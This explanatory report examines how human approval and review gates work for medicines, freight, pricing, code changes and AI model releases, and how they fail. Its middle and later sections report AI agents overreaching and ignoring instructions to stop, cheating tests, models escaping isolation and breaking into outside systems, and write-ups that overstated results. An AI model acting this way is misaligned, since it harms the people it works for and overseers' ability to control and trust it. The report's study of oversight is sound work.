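*Annex 16* requires the Qualified Person to ensure only three things personally: that the company's licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the register records the certification. The Qualified Person must also ensure 21 further points, but may delegate these checks to trained staff or outside firms. They include whether the test results meet the specification, whether the records are complete, whether auditors have inspected the factories, and whether staff have investigated anything unusual far enough to support certification.

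A Qualified Person can therefore certify a batch based on other people's reports. To keep this from becoming a formality, the rules require detailed knowledge of the manufacturing steps and continuing assurance that trust in the quality system is justified. But *Annex 16* doesn't require anyone to measure how many faulty batches Qualified Persons catch, so the evidence that their sign-off can't be avoided is much stronger than the evidence that it finds faults.

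Qualified Persons also have less discretion than planners. If something unexpected happens during manufacture, they may certify the batch only if the medicine and its ingredients meet their registered specifications and a risk assessment shows that the effect is negligible. A planner can turn a sound order into a bad one, but a Qualified Person can only delay or waste a sound batch, which can still be serious if the medicine is in short supply.

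The Qualified Person is only partly independent, because they act for the manufacturer or importer. But they also have personal legal duties, which probably make it easier for them to refuse approval than for an ordinary employee.

### Could an AI release a batch?

*Annex 16* reserves certification for a Qualified Person, so an AI can't give it, though it might still prepare the evidence. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that the EU published draft rules on this, called Annex 22, on July 7, 2025, and took comments until October 7. According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the draft requires companies to define a model's purpose, test the model, monitor its performance and have procedures for human review "where necessary".

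The draft also advised against using generative AI, including large language models, in critical manufacturing applications. Companies and other respondents wanted more freedom. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was reassessing the restriction and held a workshop in June and July 2026 to ask experts what safeguards might make such models acceptable. In minutes from June, EMA (2026) said it expected to publish the final annex in early 2027.

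If the final version allows language models to summarise test records or investigate deviations, a human will still sign, but more of the evidence behind the signature will come from a machine. A Qualified Person who reads a fluent summary may be as prone to automation bias as a developer who reads an agent's description of its own command. The rule on who signs wouldn't prevent this, so much would depend on whether the Qualified Person also looks at the original results.

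### Dangerous goods at the aircraft door

Air freight has another compulsory hold point, for dangerous goods such as flammable liquids. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's Technical Instructions, the shipper has to sign a declaration of what the package contains, and the airline may not accept the package until someone has checked it and its documents against a list. Software can now do much of the document check, but a person still checks the package for damage and correct labels.

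The dangerous-goods acceptance check applies only to goods that the shipper declares as dangerous. In 1996, a fire among chemical oxygen generators brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board. The shipping paperwork had described the generators as empty canisters. Undeclared cargo bypasses the check, just as a code change that goes straight to production bypasses review.

### When an AI does the buying and pricing

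Amazon had already moved ordering and inventory tracking to software before it began to automate negotiations with major brands, according to MIT Technology Review's *Amazon’s automation goes white collar*. AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* describes a system that helps plan warehouse labour at more than 100 North American sorting centres and is intended for "hands-off-the-wheel" operation.

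Companies often let algorithms set prices and have people intervene only in exceptional cases. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe this arrangement at the fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products and managers monitor them and can step in. Older accidents show why a company might want this oversight. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe an automatic pricing system that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another case in which thousands of products went on sale for £0.01, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. A minimum price would have prevented the £0.01 sales more reliably than a person.

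AI agents based on language models can make a wider range of commercial decisions. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and customers talked it into discounts.

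An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days. The employee's objection was only advice, whereas a rule in the payment system against selling below cost would have applied whatever the agent decided.

The losses were small because the shop was small. An agent that places orders with suppliers could do more damage before anyone noticed, and having a record of its conversations wouldn't recover the money.

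### Where should someone check physical goods?

The moment a lorry leaves is easy to identify, and a locked gate or a missing label can keep goods in the warehouse until someone approves them. Once the lorry has left, a mistake is much more expensive because the company has to find the goods, pay to bring them back and perhaps destroy them, and customers may already have used some. Software companies have the same problem when data leaks, but for physical goods it is normal.

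The best time for the check is sometimes before or after departure. If the umbrella supplier starts production as soon as it receives the order, a planner has to catch a mistake before the order goes out, weeks before any lorry moves. Medicine can travel before certification because it remains under quarantine. In either case, the check has to happen while the company can still cancel cheaply.

Whether a check is worth making there depends on the harm it does as well as the mistakes it catches. Let *p* be the share of orders that are wrong, *c* the planner's catch rate, and *f* the share of good orders that the planner spoils. If catching a wrong order saves *L*, spoiling a good one costs *H*, and each review costs *k*, then

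average gain per review = *pcL* − (1 − *p*)*fH* − *k*.

Suppose the planner catches half of the wrong orders and spoils 2% of the good ones. Catching a wrong order saves £2,000, spoiling a good one costs £300, and a review costs £5 of the planner's time.

| | Every order (1% wrong) | Flagged orders only (10% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching wrong orders | £10.00 | £100.00 |
| Lost by spoiling good orders | £5.94 | £5.40 |
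| Cost of the review | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| Average gain per review | −£0.94 | £89.60 |

With these figures, the shop loses money if the planner reviews every order but gains a good deal if the same planner reviews only the flagged ones. If a mistake cost £200,000 instead of £2,000, reviewing every order would gain the shop almost £1,000 per order. A faulty batch of medicine can cost far more than £200,000, which is a good reason to check every batch even when nearly all are sound.

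## Can people approve the plan, the rules or the release instead of every change?

When nobody has time to review every change properly, a company can ask people for fewer, larger decisions:

| A person approves | What can go unexamined |
|---|---|
| A plan, before the work starts | Whether the work follows the plan, and faults in the details |
| Standing rules for a class of actions or changes | Each individual case, including those the rule's author didn't foresee |
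| The specification and tests, instead of the code | The code, and any behaviour that the specification leaves out |
| A move to the next release stage | Most of what happens within each stage |

Reviewers can catch only the faults that are visible in what they review. Suppose ten of the online shop's changes are bad, four from flawed plans and six from coding errors. Someone who reviews only the plans and spots three of the four flawed ones stops three bad changes. A tired code reviewer who catches a fifth of the ten bad changes stops two. But if only one of the ten came from a flawed plan, the plan reviewer could stop at most one.

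### Approving the plan

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, though many of those rejections may just be requests for revision. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because nobody has written the code yet, whereas a change-approval board usually sees a change after the developers have finished it. If the agent plans a surcharge for parcels over 20 kg and the shop's limit is 25 kg, Ana can correct the plan in a sentence, but she can't tell from it whether the code will confuse grams with kilograms.

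An approved plan is also only an instruction, which the agent may not follow unless software enforces it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Software could enforce a plan by, for example, letting the agent edit only the files that the plan lists. The agent could still make mistakes within those files.

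Plans also go out of date. Halfway through the work, the agent may discover that the old pricing code makes the plan impossible. It can then stop and ask Ana, which gives her another request to answer, or improvise and build something she didn't approve.

### Do rules written in advance protect people better?

In August 2026, Yan tested standing rules on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which involved email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The person's stated goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

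One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model had already cleared eight required actions, and participants decided on the other ten. The third group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five of the required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

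| | Approved each action | AI filter first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After adjustment for the order and type of actions, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI filter, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

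Participants used the rules to decide very little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as requests, and they approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let through another 15.

Choosing "ask" can't fully explain the gap, because the people who were asked to approve each action were in effect using "ask" for everything, and they refused far more. If the rule-writers had approved only 40.3% of their 199 requests, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the other group did. The gap therefore comes from how the rule-writers answered the requests.

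Yan's experiment can't show why people who had set rules approved more. Those who most disliked an action may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the requests. That could raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group as a whole let more overreach through. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already taken precautions. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling was a poor indicator of how much they blocked.

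Some of the overreach was harmless. Everyone in the rules group who was asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, as did 88% of those who approved each action. Excluding that request, the approval rates are still 61% in the rules group and 32% in the other. The comparison is also weakened because 19 of the 35 rule-writers were recruited later, without random assignment. The original 16 showed a larger gap of 25 points, but that estimate is imprecise because the group is so small.

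### Rules that professionals write

The experiment doesn't show that rules written by professionals would protect less than case-by-case approval. Yan excluded people who worked in software, and participants had nothing at stake in a session of about 11 minutes. Participants also had only four categories to work with, and these were so broad that "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they needed.

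A professional can write a much narrower rule, such as allowing refunds of up to £50, and test it on past cases, as Morgan Stanley did with its risk score. Someone else can then decide the exceptions. But experience doesn't guarantee a good rule. Some Claude Code users had written rules so broad that they allowed any shell command.

The finding most likely to apply outside Yan's experiment is that an "ask" rule postpones the decision. Every action involving private information in the experiment was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any required work, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A company can check for this by counting how many of its rules settle a case without another request, which only 19% did in the experiment.

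The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure under which the rule must settle the matter. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission again before it makes a significant change to an authorised medical device. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software asks for three parts:

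1. **A description of the modifications.** For a program that detects strokes on brain scans, this might be retraining it on images from a new type of scanner.
2. **A modification protocol.** This sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
3. **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls them.

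Suppose the protocol requires each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans it hasn't seen before. A version that finds 93% can't be released under the plan, and neither can a version that also looks for tumours, because the plan doesn't cover tumours. In IT, companies also pre-approve whole classes of "standard changes", but often without a numerical test that each change must pass.

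FDA reviewers examine the pass mark and the choice of test data once. The manufacturer must still test and document each new version, but the reviewers don't examine it before doctors use it. A mistake in the protocol can therefore affect every later version. If all the test scans come from large city hospitals, each update could pass even as the program gets worse at reading scans from older machines in rural hospitals.

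### Approving specifications and tests instead of code

In February 2026, two companies published accounts of building software with little or no human code review. OpenAI described a team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand, starting from an empty repository in August 2025. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, directed the coding agent Codex as it produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to, and AI agents did most of the reviewing.

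The engineers didn't review all the code because there was too much of it. Over about 100 working days, a team of three would have had to read some 3,300 lines each per day, and a team of seven 1,400 each. Instead, they chose what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and checked whether the product worked. Automated checks enforced the code's structure, such as which parts could depend on which others.

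OpenAI's team kept few gates before a merge because it found that, with so many changes, waiting held up work more than fixing mistakes later did. It acknowledged that this approach would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes. The reasoning also fails for faults that nobody can undo, such as a data leak.

The second account came from StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' servers and databases. Its small AI team barred people from writing or reviewing code. The team found that agents could cheat on ordinary tests, for example by writing code that just returned "true". It therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user does and what they should get, and stored them outside the codebase to hide them from the agents. An AI model judges how often the software would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations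 of outside services such as Slack and the login service Okta.

Under this arrangement, people use their judgement to write the scenarios. Someone has to think to include, for example, a former employee who tries to log in a week after leaving. The imitations matter just as much, because if the imitation Okta never returns an error that the real one does, the product can fail even when every scenario passes. The two companies' accounts show that a small team can build working software this way, but neither gives a defect rate.

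People who know the subject but not the code can approve tests. The shop's pricing manager could check a table of 30 sample orders and their expected delivery charges, and might spot a mistake that Ben would miss. But 30 orders can't cover every combination of weight, destination and discount.

### What does a proof leave for people to check?

A mathematical proof can cover every possible order. Someone states a property of the program in a formal language, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the program has that property. A separate program, called a proof checker, then verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

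Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs.

People then have to check that the property being proved is the right one. Suppose the shop proves that its delivery charge is never negative. A program that charges nothing for every parcel would pass, and it would still pass if the shop also required that heavier parcels never cost less. The shop has to state that the charge always equals its tariff, and then somebody has to decide whether "weight" includes the packaging and what happens when a customer returns half an order. If they get this wrong, the proven program will make the same mistake every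 time.

In the CrowdStrike outage, for example, a proof that the faulty file matched its definition would have succeeded, because both had 21 inputs. Trying to prove that the program never reads past the end of its list would have exposed the missing input.

That second property is a form of memory safety, which is much easier to state than a pricing policy because it is nearly the same for every program. An approver still has to read the conditions. One of Anthropic's results is a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it doesn't establish that the library gives the right answers.

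Approving a property can still be a better use of a person's time than approving code, since the property is often shorter and closer to what the person knows. This advantage shrinks as the property becomes more complete, because a full description of a complicated program is long and easy to get wrong.

### Who can refuse to release an AI model?

AI developers make another kind of large decision when they approve a model's move from one stage to the next. The stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) are research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

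Releasing a model to staff may be as important as releasing it to the public. During research, a model trains without internet access. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. A fault at this stage could affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

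On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working gate than the record of a change-approval board that rejected nothing all year. The refusal came the day before the company's developer conference, when it was presumably embarrassing. But one refusal doesn't show what share of bad releases the gate would catch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points to a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. The UK's AI Security Institute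 found that this model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also rejected only the 6.1 version, and planned to build later versions from the same base model.

The people who assess risk at OpenAI don't make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

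OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also commits the company not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI must document why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. This makes a careless approval harder to defend later, but OpenAI itself decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Competition may make a developer less willing to refuse a release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's rules may change, because it was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

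OpenAI also wants to change what approvers receive. A safety case, used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should require structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, and OpenAI was still working on the framework for them. A safety case gives the approver specific claims to challenge, but the approver still has to notice what the argument leaves out, as with a proof.

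Both of OpenAI's best-known incidents of 2026 happened during research, before any decision about release. In July, models escaped their isolation during an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release review might never have covered it.

On September 20, an agent in a training task exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a person began investigating within about 18 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. So during research, someone also needs the authority to stop work already under way. OpenAI has since automated some of these stops, and software now pauses the work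 if a research model reaches the internet.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, which the company rewrote in 2026, gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. A safety official therefore shared in the decision, whereas OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. Before going ahead, the two executives had to inform, but did not need consent from, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of the board's members.

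Under both companies' arrangements, the developer decides whether to release its own product. Jackson argues that no private company should make that decision, because it loses money and customers if it delays. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI's decision. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, much as the FDA must agree to a device maker's plan. A government reviewer would be more independent, but would still need enough expertise and access to recognise a dangerous model. Much of the evidence would also have to come from the company that wants to release it.

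## What keeps human review meaningful when machines do the work before it?

Even if a company asks people to approve only plans and releases, someone will still need to examine some changes one at a time. Engineers and researchers have proposed many ways to help people do this more effectively. Several have promising test results, but few of the tests measured whether reviewers caught more bad changes.

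### Sending people the riskiest changes

Meta gives each proposed code change, or "diff", a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious incident. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) describe two versions in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. The older one is a statistical formula that weighs about a dozen facts, such as how many files the change touches and how well the author knows them. The newer one is a language model that Meta trained on past changes, each labelled with whether it had caused an incident. Unlike the formula, it also reads the code.

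Abreu and colleagues tried both versions on past changes:

| Share of changes flagged | Dangerous changes flagged by the formula | Dangerous changes flagged by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

If reviewers have time for only a tenth of the changes, the tenth that the language model flags contains about four times as many dangerous ones as a random tenth would. But 58% of the dangerous changes are not flagged. If Ben, the online shop's reviewer, examined only the flagged changes and caught half of the dangerous ones among them, he would stop about 21% of all the dangerous changes.

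Meta also ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. For half of the trial, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, report that this raised comments by 6%, the share of changes abandoned by 13%, and the share that ended up below the high-risk threshold by 9.6%. Reviewers didn't reject significantly more changes and spent only about 1% more time looking at the code, so the warning may have mattered more than the extra reading.

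The trial didn't measure incidents, so a lower score could mean the author had made the change safer or had only altered something the model responds to.

Meta uses the score at the other end of the scale too, to decide which changes can skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR, which works roughly as follows for changes written by AI:

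1. It excludes certain code, such as code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. For some AI tools, it also requires 60 days without an incident from the same type of task.
2. It checks the risk score. Types of task with a good record qualify if the change is in the safest half, and others only if it is in the safest fifth.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code and must be highly confident that every part of the change is safe.
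4. The change joins the shared code after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes, including some that people wrote. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. But Meta chose these changes for their low risk. In the earlier test of the language model, the safer half of changes contained only 11% of the dangerous ones, so its incident rate would have been about an eighth of the riskier half's. RADAR's other filters would widen that gap. The results suggest that Meta can identify changes that don't need a reviewer, but not that the AI reviewer is as good as a person.

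A risk score for code also misses changes that reach production by other routes. Meta (2025) says that configuration changes are another large source of incidents and need separate models, which were at an earlier stage of development.

### AI review before human review

Another way to save reviewers' time is to have an AI comment first. The author fixes what the AI finds, and a person reviews the result. This should remove some obvious faults, but it can also influence the person's judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

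A study from April 2026 is sometimes relevant to whether the human review is still needed. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared agents' pull requests on GitHub by who had reviewed them:

| | Reviewed only by AI (281) | Reviewed only by people (1,176) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Closed without merging | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

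Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI can't effectively replace human reviewers. But a merge rate doesn't measure safety, because it counts good and bad changes alike. Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests are bad. A team that merges 45, including 2 bad ones, is much safer than a team that merges 68, including 14 bad ones, because it stops 90% of the bad changes rather than 30%.

The reviewers may not have caused the difference either. Maintainers probably take more interest in the pull requests they review themselves, and may leave unwanted ones to the AI. This explanation fits the larger share of AI-reviewed pull requests that are still open.

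Chowdhury and colleagues also found that many AI comments were noise. In 60% of the abandoned pull requests that only AI had reviewed, no more than 30% of the comments concerned a serious problem. They didn't do the same analysis for merged pull requests, so they can't tell whether noisy comments led people to abandon their pull requests.

AI reviewers may also focus on the wrong things. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 AI reviews with human ones and found that security accounted for 2.0% of the AI's comments and 19.1% of people's. The AI commented most often on best practices and standards, at 30.8%. Because these figures are shares, an AI that wrote ten times as many comments as people would raise security about as often as they do, but a reviewer would have to find those comments among all the others.

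More AI output can also take up the time it was meant to save. In a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, a tool turned reviewers' comments into AI-written corrections. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for also checking the corrections. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the corrections to authors and collapsed them for reviewers. The trial measured time, so it doesn't show whether the extra checking caught any mistakes.

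### Planting faults, as airports do

Airports have the most experience testing reviewers during ordinary work. Real bombs and guns are very rare in hand luggage, so many airports use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the system then reveals the fake. The airport records the share of fakes that each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

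Threat image projection gives screeners regular feedback and lets the airport measure their hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

Planting threats could also counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which trained screeners caught more banned objects when these were common, and the improvement lasted after the objects became rare again. But airports ordinarily plant few threats. Fakes made up only about 2% of the images in a field study described below, so feedback may help more than the slight rise in the number of threats.

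The main weakness is that some of the images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them and found that 34% had visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to recognise fakes, their hit rate no longer measures how well they find weapons.

Planted faults would be harder to use in software. A screener has seconds to judge an image, but a code reviewer may spend ten minutes on a planted change that the team will throw away. The company must also keep the fault from reaching customers if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic avoided that risk by changing only the text of the prompt its testers saw. That was a single experiment, and published results from routine use in code review are hard to find.

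### Rotating reviewers and auditing long streaks

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations rotate the people who oversee AI agents and train them to notice their own fatigue. Airports already rotate screeners. EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a break or does another job.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested the usual 20-minute limit on screening sessions for four months at an international airport. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to 20. In the longer sessions, the hit rate stayed stable when the flow of bags was light or average, but fell over time when the flow was heavy, because screeners sped up. In an earlier study they describe, the hit rate also fell when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, from 94% to 92% after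 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

Screeners in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired and worked for about 35 minutes on average, so those still working after 50 minutes may have been the most alert. Even so, the study suggests that the pace of work matters at least as much as its length. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, specialists reading mammograms mostly got better during a session, possibly because they could look at each image for as long as they needed. Code reviewers can usually take their time too, unless the queue is long.

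Rotation has therefore been tested, but in visual searches, and the results don't strongly support a fixed time limit. In code review, rotation also has a drawback that it doesn't have at airports. A new reviewer may not know the pricing code and could miss a fault that a tired expert would have seen.

Another proposal is to audit reviewers who have approved many changes in a row. Suppose 4% of changes are bad, and a careful reviewer catches half of them and never rejects a good one. That reviewer rejects 2% of changes, so the chance of *n* approvals in a row is 0.98ⁿ, or about 13% for 100 changes and 5% for 150. A streak of 150 is a reason for a colleague to re-examine some of the approved changes, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because about five in 100 careful reviewers will approve their next 150 changes by chance.

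Streak audits, which are triggered by a long run of approvals, appear to be untested. They would be of little use in teams where authors fix faults before approval, because even careful reviewers there rarely reject a change. A careless reviewer could also avoid an audit by rejecting a change now and then.

### Making approval take thought

Some designs, called *cognitive forcing*, require effort from a person before they can approve. One version requires people to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. For example, Ben might have to write down the correct delivery charge for three sample orders before the tool shows him the agent's code and the AI's review.

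Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than when the AI's answer and explanation appeared immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so busy staff would probably look for ways around them.

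Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

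Neither experiment involved code. Two extra minutes on each of 200 changes would also add more than six and a half hours of review, so cognitive forcing is more practical for the few changes that a risk score flags.

*Number matching* protects logins that need approval on a phone, and it takes only seconds. Without it, an attacker who has stolen a password can send repeated requests until the owner taps "approve", as happened to an Uber contractor in September 2022. Microsoft reported that year that about 1% of users accept a simple request the first time. With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone. The account owner can't see the attacker's screen, so a careless tap is no longer enough. The attacker has to trick the owner into entering the number, for example by phoning and pretending to be from the IT department.

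Number matching works because the person has the number only if the request is genuine. Ana, who is supervising a coding agent, can see everything on her own screen, so if she had to copy a number before each command, she could do it without reading the command. The method would be more useful for preventing an agent from approving its own requests, if the number had to go through a separate device the agent couldn't control.

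### Evidence that the author didn't write

A careful reviewer can still go wrong if all the evidence comes from the agent that did the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results, so a reviewer who relied on the write-ups would have overrated the work.

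Reviewers seem to be aware of the problem. In October 2026, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, published a survey of 239 software practitioners who answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly once they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
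| Block the change if they can't verify one part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents trusted tests less when an AI had written the code, and some complained that AI-written tests were superficial. They relied instead on their own reasoning, which takes the most time. But these habits are self-reported, and GitHub records show that reviewers approve more of the AI agents' work as they gain experience.

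Reviewers would have better reason to rely on the tests if someone other than the agent wrote them. The pricing manager's table of sample orders could serve as the test for the delivery charge if the shop hid it from the agent, as StrongDM did with its scenarios. Having a second AI write the tests is cheaper, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and finds 80 of them when it checks its own work. An independent reviewer that also catches 80% would leave only 4 of the remaining 20. A second copy of the same model might find only 5 and leave 15, because the remaining 20 are mistakes the model tends to miss.

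*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) could not measure how often this happens, because its data didn't identify the models or the real faults. It suggests planting known faults and comparing reviewers built on the same model, a related model and an independent one. Independent evidence costs money, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that the amount required should depend on the risk. A dangerous change might need separately written tests, security checks and a staged rollout, while a documentation fix needs far less.

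Reviewers could also see what a change does by running it. The shop could run the old and new pricing code on last month's orders and list every charge that differs. If Ben expected changes only for parcels over 25 kg and the list includes a 2 kg parcel, he has found a fault without reading the code. Before asking for permission to run a command, the system could run it on a copy of the project and show which files it changed. Both methods miss effects that don't occur in the trial, such as an error on an order type that nobody placed last month.

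Provenance, the record of where a change came from, is a third kind of evidence. Ben can use it to find out which parts an AI wrote, who instructed the AI, whether a person or an agent wrote the tests, and who will answer questions. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code.

Provenance records are unreliable when contributors have to volunteer the information. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. About half of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use, but the Linux kernel's experience suggests that many people would ignore such a rule. Records that the agent's software creates automatically would be more complete. Ben would still have to judge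 whether the code was right, because even a complete record would only show him where it came from.

### Matching agents' output to reviewers' time

If reviewers can judge only so many changes well, a company can limit how many its agents submit. Suppose the agents open 20 changes a day and reviewers can examine 12 carefully. The queue grows by 8 a day, or 40 a week. The company could instead cap open agent changes at 24. Once the cap is reached, an agent has to wait for a decision before it opens another change. The average wait is the number of open changes divided by the number reviewers finish each day, so at the cap it is 24/12, or two days.

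A limit like this keeps the queue short, but reviewers under pressure can still make room by approving changes unread. Agents, or the people instructing them, can also get around the limit by putting more into each change, so the shop would need to limit the size of changes too.

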